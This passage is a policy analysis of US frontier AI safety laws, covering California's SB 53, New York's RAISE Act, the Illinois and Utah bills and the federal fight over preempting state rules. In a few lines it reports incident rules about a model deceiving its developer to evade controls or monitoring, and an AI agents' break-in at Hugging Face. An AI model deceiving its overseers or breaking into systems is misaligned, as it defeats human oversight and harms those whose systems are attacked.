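The hardest questions came from Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice chair, who asked how legislators could know that they would not stifle innovation and whether "nefarious" people would obey the law. Wiener answered that the bill was aimed at the few companies that could afford to build the largest models. Bauer-Kahan added that criminals would not identify themselves, but employees might warn the state about them. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

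The Assembly passed SB 53 the next day by 59 votes to 7, according to the official count in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025). Some reports gave the vote as 57 to 7, and a Senate analysis from that night gave a provisional 45 to 7. The totals probably differ because members can add their votes after the first count, as long as this doesn't change the result. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on 13 September by 29 votes to 8.

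The seven Assembly members who voted no were all Republicans. Four Republicans voted yes, including Dixon, while nine Republicans and five Democrats did not vote. SB 53 had lost the unanimous support it had in May, when it contained no safety rules. But it passed by a much wider margin than SB 1047, which the Assembly had passed by 48 to 16.

### Why Newsom signed SB 53

The legislature passed both frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, so it was never the main obstacle. It is harder to explain why Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second. He vetoed two other bills on 13 October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, and they offer a useful comparison.

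SB 7, the workplace bill against "robo bosses", would have required employers to tell workers when automated systems helped make decisions about them, and barred them from relying on those systems alone to discipline or fire anyone. AB 1064 was a children's chatbot bill by Bauer-Kahan, who had presented SB 53 on the Assembly floor. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage dangerous behavior such as self-harm. Newsom wrote that SB 7's notice requirements were too broad and that AB 1064 might unintentionally keep children from using such products at all.

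Public opinion can't explain these decisions, because protecting workers and children from AI is also very popular, and most polls had found majority support for SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Popular support may explain why he promised another attempt in his veto message.

Explaining Newsom's signature by SB 53's wider coalition has the same weakness. The California Federation of Labor Unions and Common Sense Media both supported SB 53, but Newsom vetoed the bills they sponsored, SB 7 and AB 1064 respectively. If these groups could have won his signature by themselves, they would probably have won it for the bills they cared about most. Their support may still have helped by showing him that people outside the AI safety movement wanted SB 53.

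The content of the bills explains more. SB 53 places its main duties on a few very rich companies, and mostly requires them to publish and follow plans that several of them already had. SB 7 would have covered employers throughout the economy, and AB 1064 would have restricted a product that companies were already selling to children. On the day he vetoed AB 1064, Newsom signed SB 243, a milder chatbot bill that requires safety protocols and warnings. In 2026 he also signed SB 947, a new workplace AI bill. In all three areas, he rejected one bill and signed another that he considered more workable.

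That pattern doesn't show that every cut to SB 53 was necessary. Nobody knows whether Newsom would have vetoed a bill with audits starting in 2030, three years after he had to leave office. His staff took part in the negotiations, so the final text probably reflected what he would accept, but negotiators often ask for more than they need.

The Working Group's influence is easier to trace, because Wiener added disclosure and incident-reporting rules within three weeks of its report, and several provisions follow its recommendations closely. The report also addressed Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 was not based on evidence. Newsom had asked for the advice, so rejecting a moderate bill based on it would have been awkward. Neither SB 7 nor AB 1064 had comparable backing from a panel he had convened.

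The group's authority helped Newsom accept a transparency law, but its report did not settle the bill's contents or how strong the law would be. Legislators dropped the audits, although the group had emphasised independent evaluation, and raised the revenue threshold, although it had warned against judging developers by their size. The group had also wanted policymakers to be able to update both the number and the kind of threshold, but legislators replaced the Attorney General's power to do so with an advisory report. Sponsors, Anthropic and the trade associations all quoted the group in support of different positions.

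Divisions within the industry also helped the bill. When Dixon asked why the large platforms had not taken a position, Wiener said he couldn't speak for them but noted that they had not come to oppose it. Anthropic's endorsement let supporters say that a company could build frontier models under the bill's rules. The endorsement came on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments, so it can't have caused those cuts. The milder text probably contributed to the industry's division by making it easier for Anthropic to support the bill and for its rivals to stay silent.

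The failure of the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws had a more limited effect. The US Senate removed it from a budget bill on 1 July 2025, a week before Wiener expanded SB 53. Its removal may have encouraged him, since a ban might have made the larger bill pointless. But he had introduced SB 53 months before the moratorium became a serious threat, and the Working Group's report is enough to explain why he expanded it in July. The threat had also returned by the time Newsom decided on the bill. MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) reported in September that a moratorium was "back in play" in Congress.

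Political ambition is the least useful explanation, because Newsom had similar ambitions when he vetoed SB 1047 and when he signed SB 53, and they could account for either decision. He was a likely presidential candidate, and signing SB 53 let him claim leadership on an issue where Washington had done little. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* called the law the country's first enforceable framework for the most advanced AI systems. Wiener, who announced a campaign for Congress in October 2025, gained from passing an AI law, and this may have made him more willing to compromise. But he had also kept working on the subject after the veto, which could reflect conviction as much as ambition.

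### Weakened by industry, or built to last?

People who think industry weakened SB 53 can cite the privacy committee's list of cuts, which the committee said were meant to address opponents' concerns. Unlike the July text, the final law has no audits, and it protects fewer whistleblowers and requires fewer incident reports. But it is much stronger than the bill the Senate passed in May, which would not have regulated the safety of frontier models. SB 1047, which never became law, was stronger than either.

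The trade associations did not get everything they wanted, and at the end they still opposed the bill unless it was amended. The governor's staff also took part in the negotiations. It is therefore fair to say that the bill was weakened after July, but saying that industry weakened it attributes to companies changes that Newsom may have wanted for his own reasons.

The opposite view is that a modest law has a better chance of surviving. Companies have less reason to attack rules that resemble what they already do, and courts are more likely to accept a duty to disclose facts than a ban on releasing a model. The provision on equivalent federal rules should also help SB 53's incident reports coexist with a future national system. Legislators can strengthen a working law later, and they have time to restore the audits because losing them makes no practical difference before 2030.

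This argument is a good defense of choosing disclosure over mandatory safeguards, but a poor defense of several of the September cuts. Protecting contractors would hardly have made the law more vulnerable in court. Removing the Attorney General's power to update the law's coverage probably made it less durable, since developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, but the legislature would have to pass a new bill each time to adopt them, and opponents could fight each bill.

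### SB 53 in operation

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counted more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in 2025. Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. As both supporters and critics had expected, a company that already had a safety policy needed to do little more than adapt it.

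The first prominent dispute over the law came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities as high, and the group said OpenAI's own framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods.

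The dispute shows both a benefit and a weakness of letting companies write their own rules. Without a published framework, an outside group would have had nothing to compare with the release. But a company can more easily deny breaking its promises if it wrote them vaguely. The July bill would have required auditors to say whether a plan was clear enough to check. Under the final law, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, and would have to persuade a court that the company had broken its own plan.

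The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which killed no one, exposed a gap in SB 53's incident rules. Under the final law, an incident without death or injury generally qualifies only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether a particular break-in meets that test, so the law may not give the state the early warning that incident reports are supposed to provide.

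Outsiders have had little way to judge how well companies comply with the confidential parts of the law. Incident reports, whistleblower reports to the Attorney General and summaries of internal risks are all exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must publish anonymised totals each year, but only from 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology's first advice on the thresholds and the plan for CalCompute are due by the same date.

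Enforcement also depends on money. The state's Department of Justice told legislators in 2025 that it could not carry out the law without additional funding. It requested $2 million a year, which is twice the maximum fine for a single violation.

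## New York and other states as a comparison

Unions, child-safety groups, a leading developer and a governor's expert panel all helped California's SB 53, so that state's experience alone can't show which of them mattered. New York, Illinois and Utah considered similar bills with different supporters. New York's governor replaced most of her state's bill with California's text. Illinois passed a law with an audit rule that California had dropped, and Utah's bill died without a final vote.

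### New York's bill as it passed

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It passed the Assembly 119 to 22 and the Senate 58 to 1 in June 2025, three months before California's legislature approved SB 53. Assembly Republicans split almost evenly, with 24 for and 22 against.

The text that passed, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required safeguards against such a risk. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, that could have included Safe Superintelligence,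 which has no revenue but is thought to be training large models.

*New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, lists yearly audits and whistleblower protections among the provisions that Governor Kathy Hochul's later amendments removed. But the bill that passed in June contained neither, so both probably come from an earlier draft.

### Six months of lobbying

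In New York, the hardest bargaining over a bill often begins after the legislature passes it. According to MultiState, legislators traditionally wait to send the governor a bill until she requests it, and she can delay that request until December. She can then offer to sign the bill if legislators agree to "chapter amendments", which are changes they pass the following year. Governor Hochul could therefore demand changes to the RAISE Act long after legislators had publicly voted on it.

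Trade associations first asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. *NetChoice NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (Hedger, 2025), written on behalf of an association of internet companies, argued that the bill would add to a patchwork of state rules and place liability on the wrong people. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers and academics, had warned legislators that frontier labs would cut back their work in the state. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reports that technology companies and universities later spent roughly $17,000 to $25,000 in a month on advertisements against the bill.

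The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth over $250,000 in New York in 2025 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements against the RAISE Act and other state bills, according to Transformer. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) names Y Combinator as another backer of the campaign for a veto. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta also concentrated their lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act.

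New York has few frontier developers but many start-ups and investors, and some of them also organised. Partners at several New York venture firms signed the letter *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (Aarons, Blau and colleagues). Ron Conway, the California investor whom some supporters of SB 1047 blamed for its veto, also signed it.

Transformer lists labour groups, start-ups, investors and Geoffrey Hinton among the RAISE Act's supporters. More than 150 parents signed a letter to Governor Hochul organised by The Tech Oversight Project (2025) and ParentsTogether. According to the New York State Senate, the state's AFL-CIO and a public employees' union spoke at an event for a package of bills that included the RAISE Act.

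The RAISE Act does not seem to have been a priority for New York's unions, however. New York State AFL-CIO's *Legislative Alert* (2026) promotes a bill that would make employers report how AI affects their workforce. In *TESTIMONY* (2026), the communications workers' union CWA District 1 asked senators for limits on surveillance and automated management. It named two other bills but not the RAISE Act, though Hochul had already signed it.

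### Hochul's rewrite

On 9 December 2025, Hochul sent the legislature a draft that replaced the RAISE Act's text with SB 53's, almost word for word. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that AI companies and start-ups had been urging major changes and suggesting that the bill match SB 53 more closely. The draft allowed 15 days for incident reports and capped every penalty at $1 million, according to The American Prospect. An anonymous source complained to Transformer that a law "always meant to be a floor" would "suddenly become the ceiling."

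The sponsors at first refused, and City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes an apparent stalemate. The sponsors then won back several provisions, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

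| Provision | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Theft of a model that has hurt nobody | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Generally not reportable | Generally not reportable |
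| State access to redacted parts of safety plans | Yes, unless federal law forbids it | No stated right | No stated right |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Special whistleblower protection | None | None | For some safety staff |

The definition of an incident matters more than the 72-hour deadline, which the sponsors emphasised. The June version would have required developers to report a stolen model, a critical failure of safety controls or a model acting on its own, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. New York removed most of that by copying 12 lines from California's law, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The state will therefore get faster reports about a much smaller set of incidents. The AI agents' break-in at Hugging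 Face would have had a good chance of meeting the June definition, but it is unclear whether the final text covers it, as is also the case with SB 53.

The June bill would also have let the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division see safety plans with only the redactions that federal law required. The final text, published by the New York State Senate, instead copies SB 53's redaction rules and does not entitle officials to read the full version. The Attorney General could still seek the redacted material in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

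New York's law may prove stronger than California's in one respect, because it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on large developers, that can write regulations. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that New York can use this power to add transparency requirements, whereas California relied on existing agencies. If its leaders want to, the office could restore some of what the sponsors lost without another bill. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country", which is fair with regard to its deadlines, repeat penalties and rule-making power, but California gives whistleblowers more protection.

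SB 53 was clearly the model for the compromise. The source of the cuts is clearer in New York than in California because Hochul proposed them in a single document. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Senator Wiener's office who had made particular edits to SB 53, a spokesperson said it was "unable to answer these questions." Lobbyists asked for a text like California's and Hochul proposed one, but she may have had her own reasons. She presented the law as building on California's framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, and matching rules are easier to defend when federal officials are complaining about a patchwork of state laws.

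Several opponents of the RAISE Act softened after Governor Hochul amended it to align with California's law. In June, the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) said that the act and other bills would "squander" New York's position in AI. In December, Tech:NYC called alignment with California "a positive step". The American Innovators Network thanked Hochul for her amendments in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, though it still objected to a patchwork of state laws.

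### Illinois: stricter, with the developers' support

Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, sponsored Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 in May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. It takes its revenue threshold from California, and its 72-hour deadline and penalties match New York's. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which no earlier state law had done.

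WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. The Secure AI Project, which had co-sponsored SB 53, helped shape the Illinois bill. TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The auditors only have to check whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether its models are safe. But OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project showed that people can disagree even about compliance when the framework is vague. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project pointed out that a company could also follow its plan faithfully and still release something dangerous.

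Illinois's law is evidence that audits don't always turn the leading developers against a bill. It doesn't prove that California could have kept the audits it dropped, since by 2026 the companies were already publishing frameworks that an auditor could check. The AI incidents of summer 2026 can't explain the change in the developers' response, because the legislature had already voted. The companies also have time to prepare for the audits, which start in the second of the law's two stages, after most provisions take effect in January 2027 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

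OpenAI had earlier supported a very different Illinois bill. Senator Bill Cunningham's SB 3444 would have protected developers who met certain conditions from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows that it went to the AI and social media panel in February and no further. According to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, later said the company's blanket support had been an oversight and that OpenAI had never supported the liability shield.

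### Utah: a Republican bill that failed

Republicans control Utah's legislature and sponsored its frontier AI bill, HB 286. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) names Representative Doug Fiefia as chief sponsor and Michael McKell as Senate sponsor. The bill would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, summarise their risk assessments and protect whistleblowers. Its maximum penalties were the same as in New York's amended law.

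Fiefia presented the bill mainly as a way to protect children. Child-safety groups and AI experts helped write it, and he claimed support from 90 percent of Utah voters, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. The Washington Examiner's conservative opinion article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) defended the bill as a measured one that created no new agency or private right to sue.

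The White House was probably the decisive opponent. On 12 February 2026, a one-sentence memo from its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), called the bill "unfixable". A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that officials had urged Fiefia to drop the bill and offered no changes that would satisfy them. The House majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to "circle" the bill, which set it aside, and Utah Public Radio (2026) reports that it never received a final vote.

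That sequence doesn't prove that the memo stopped the bill, because bills stall for many reasons. But Utah's legislators did not oppose AI rules in general. Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, reports that bills on non-consensual deepfakes and companion chatbots were still advancing. Modest content probably helped SB 53 win Newsom's signature, but Utah's similar bill stalled after the administration rejected its whole approach.

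### SB 53 as a template

Within months of SB 53's signing, OpenAI was encouraging other states to follow California. WAMC (2025) reports that Lehane called New York's RAISE Act "a real step towards forging a national standard". Ha (2025) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the act. In April 2026, Lehane's colleague Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators that Illinois, California and New York could lead by adopting "aligned frameworks", though OpenAI still thought the federal government was better placed to lead.

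A company that already complies with SB 53 can follow another state's copy of it at little cost, and an agreed text gives lobbyists something to offer a governor in place of a stricter bill. So a company's support for a copy of SB 53 doesn't show that it would have chosen the original. Some industry groups don't accept the template. TechNet opposed Illinois's audits, and the American Innovators Network still considers similar state laws a patchwork.

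States that copied California's SB 53 have also added requirements. New York shortened the reporting deadline and created a regulator, and Illinois added audits. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20 percent of the US population but 40 percent of its AI market. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls their laws "essentially a national framework". If companies apply the strictest rule everywhere for convenience, each addition could spread beyond the state that made it. SB 53 would then have limited how far New York's law went while giving Illinois a base to build on.

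### What recurs in five bills

Counting SB 1047, the four states produced five prominent bills and three laws. In four of the five cases, a governor or the White House intervened late, and the bill was weakened or failed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and his staff negotiated over SB 53. Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act, and the White House opposed HB 286. The exception was Illinois, where Pritzker indicated that he would sign the bill legislators sent him.

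Union involvement varied much more. California's union federation supported SB 53, New York's unions supported the RAISE Act without making it a priority, and no union seems to have played a prominent role in Illinois or Utah. Illinois still passed the only audit requirement, so a frontier AI law evidently doesn't need strong union backing. That backing could still have mattered in California, which passed the first such law.

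A local AI industry doesn't reliably predict the outcome either. California, home to most of the leading developers, and New York, which has a large community of start-ups and investors, both weakened their bills. Illinois has much less at stake and passed a stricter law, which fits the idea that local companies make legislators cautious. But Utah also has no leading developer, and its bill failed.

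Popularity explains even less, since campaigners reported 84 percent support for the bill in New York and 90 percent in Utah.

Five cases can disprove a claim that a factor is necessary or sufficient, but they can't show how much each factor contributes, because they differ in too many ways at once, including party control, timing, the text of the bill and the president's attitude. The cases also aren't independent, since New York and Illinois borrowed from California, and many of the same companies, associations and safety groups lobbied in more than one state. Illinois may have passed its bill easily because legislators there were persuasive, or because California and New York had already faced the strongest opposition. To separate those explanations, researchers would need more states that wrote their bills independently, which are harder to find now that SB 53 has become a template.

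## Congress, the White House and the attempt to override state laws

Congress can override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Since May 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and President Trump have tried several times to override state AI laws. Most Democrats opposed these attempts, and other Republicans helped block them. But Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, co-sponsors the main frontier AI bill in the House, which would override all three states' laws for three years.

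### How the 2025 moratorium failed

The first attempt was a short section in the budget bill that the House passed 215 to 214 in May 2025. It would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back federal proposal limit AI regulation* reports that supporters wanted to prevent a patchwork of rules that could hold American firms back in competition with China. The House vote is weak evidence of support for that idea, because members were also voting on taxes, Medicaid and immigration. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the AI section. By 18 June she opposed it publicly, as did Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025).

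Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. Under the Senate version, a state could still have regulated AI, but it would have lost access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025).

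State officials from both parties objected. Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* describes a letter in which 40 attorneys general warned that the ban could override parts of older privacy laws as well as new AI laws. More than 260 state lawmakers also wrote to Congress, according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*.

On 27 June, 17 Republican governors (2025) praised the budget bill but asked congressional leaders to remove "one small portion of it", the pause on state AI laws. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, formerly Trump's press secretary, led the group. The others included the governors of Georgia, Tennessee and Utah, and many Republican-run states had AI laws to protect, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025). Republican senators could dismiss a complaint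 from California more easily than one from their own governors.

Over the following weekend, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a weaker version. Brown and O'Brien (2025) report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that it would have lasted five years and tried to exempt laws protecting children, as well as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI copies of an artist's voice. Critics said states could still lose the power to enforce a law if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. On Monday 30 June, a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) wrote to senators opposing the new text.

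Blackburn abandoned the deal that night. She said in a statement that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She then joined Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, in proposing to strike the whole section. The Senate voted after four in the morning on 1 July. *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (Bill Sponsor, 2025) records the result as 99 to 1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium.

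### Why 99 to 1 overstates the agreement

Cruz voted to remove his own provision, although he still supported it. He said many other senators "would prefer not to vote" on the question, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Once Blackburn sided with the Democrats, the amendment to remove the moratorium was likely to pass. A Republican who voted against it would probably not have saved the moratorium, and would have given future opponents material for campaign ads.

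Republican leaders also cared more about the budget bill than about AI. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Tillis and Rand Paul of Kentucky had already said they would oppose the whole bill, which left room for only one more defection. Keeping a section that had angered governors in Republican states would therefore have been a serious risk. The bill later passed the Senate 51 to 50.

Jim Steyer, head of Common Sense Media, said the moratorium had still looked as if it might survive just hours before the vote. Cruz claimed the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not withdrawn. He had reason to exaggerate, but on Monday both sides evidently thought the outcome was uncertain. The Senate never held a roll call on the five-year version, which would have measured senators' views far better.

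The amendment's two sponsors rejected a ban that put nothing in place of state laws, but they did not oppose national rules in principle. Blackburn wanted Congress to pass children's safety and privacy laws before it blocked the states. Cantwell said the vote would let senators work together on "a new federal framework", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

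### The defence bill and two presidential orders

House leaders tried again in November 2025, when they considered adding preemption to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and members dislike voting against. Trump publicly supported the idea this time, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). In July, the best evidence of his support had been Cruz's account of a conversation with him.

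Opponents also had experience fighting preemption. On 25 November, 36 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to reject a moratorium, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). The next day, Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, and other members of Congress wrote to House and Senate leaders to oppose both the plan to add preemption to the defence bill and an executive order that Trump was considering. Republican leaders left preemption out of the bill.

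Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. The order also called for a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI.

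A president can't cancel a state law by order, as Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out. The order therefore relied on lawsuits, money and political pressure. Pressure seems to have worked in Utah, where a frontier AI bill stalled after the White House opposed it. But Governor Hochul still signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's stricter law the following July.

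In June 2026, Trump issued an order calling for a "voluntary framework" to give the federal government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that developers now face licensing in practice.

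The administration opposes binding AI laws but still intervenes with frontier developers. Trump prefers control he can apply case by case. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). Under this approach, a company can negotiate with the president but can't easily predict what he will require, and the public can't check whether he treats competitors equally.

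### Divisions among Republicans

Republican technology investors and populists disagree over AI regulation. The investors want light national rules and few state ones. Their allies include David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser when Trump signed the December order. The populists distrust technology companies. One of them, Senator Josh Hawley, has a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. In September 2026, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington that also featured Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

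Republican leaders in Congress did not fit neatly into either camp. Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies "can self-regulate" and that a moratorium on AI development would cause the country to lose its lead over China. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, wanted a "light touch" but said that guardrails for the most advanced models "make sense to me". He said this the same day Trump posted about needing only a strong president, and a few days after Trump's allies and critics had begun to react to warnings from AI companies' own staff. Thom Tillis, the only senator to vote for the moratorium on state AI laws, rejected Trump's description of the danger as a "hoax". He wanted the industry to write the first rules and Congress to turn some of them into law.

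Supporters of preemption also disagree about what should replace state laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, favours overriding state laws, but in June he declined to back the bill that Trahan was drafting with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. He said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee instead, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, partly endorsed the bill in October and supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue".

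### Divisions among Democrats

Democrats disagree mainly about what they should concede to get a federal law. On 4 June 2026, Trahan and Obernolte released a draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. The same day, a House Democratic commission led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation all opposed the draft's preemption of state laws. Gottheimer is one of the party's best-known moderates, so the disagreement is not simply between the party's left and its centre.

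Trahan and Obernolte introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, as SB 53 does, and would require outside evaluations of their models. Trahan described it as only a first step. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that many Democrats called the bill a nonstarter and that party leaders resented Trahan for bypassing them. Yet House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had cited her work in September as an example of what Democrats were doing about AI.

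By October, members of Congress had a crowded field of proposals:

| Proposal | Main backers | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require published safety frameworks and outside evaluation; preempt state laws on AI development for three years |
| Senate negotiations | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Make developers guard against catastrophic risks under federal oversight |
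| AI testing bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Create a testing programme in the Energy Department |
| Shutdown bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Legislative framework | Cantwell (D) | Provide constant oversight by government and independent experts; no mention of preemption |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (D) | Ban the development of superintelligence |

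Senate negotiators were also considering a legal duty of care for AI companies, federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Together, these could have given safety groups a stronger rule than any state has passed and companies the override of state laws they wanted. But senators still disagreed about how far the bill should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026), and Cantwell was not part of the negotiations.

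Even public ownership of AI companies has drawn interest across party lines. In June, Sanders proposed that the federal government take a 50 percent stake in the largest AI firms. Within days, Trump said that he would meet companies to discuss federal stakes, and that "pieces could be given to the American public". Sanders wanted board seats so that the government could block harmful decisions, whereas Trump spoke mainly about sharing the money.

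Sponsoring a bill carries little political risk, and none of these proposals had reached a floor vote by October. A Republican who sponsors a kill-switch bill hasn't yet had to defy the president to pass it. The list shows that members of both parties want to be associated with AI safety, but it is weaker evidence of support than a roll-call vote would be.

### What companies want from Washington

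OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz prefer national rules to separate state ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz in May 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of regulation. Google also supported leaving AI regulation to Congress. In June 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging senators to pass the moratorium. Andreessen Horowitz wants the government to punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate how companies develop it, so it would probably object as much to a strict federal law as to a strict state one.

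Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2025 that a ten-year ban was too blunt while Congress had no plan. He asked for a national transparency standard. Anthropic did not object to every form of federal preemption, which helps explain the bill it circulated a year later.

Lobbying budgets poorly predict who wins these disputes. In 2024, the last full year before the moratorium fight, Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying, while OpenAI spent about $1.8 million and Anthropic $720,000. Those totals cover all subjects, including children's safety, privacy and competition for Meta, but exclude spending by trade associations and super PACs. In July 2025, companies lost to state officials who had far less money, partly because senators needed those officials' goodwill at home.

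### Anthropic's draft bill

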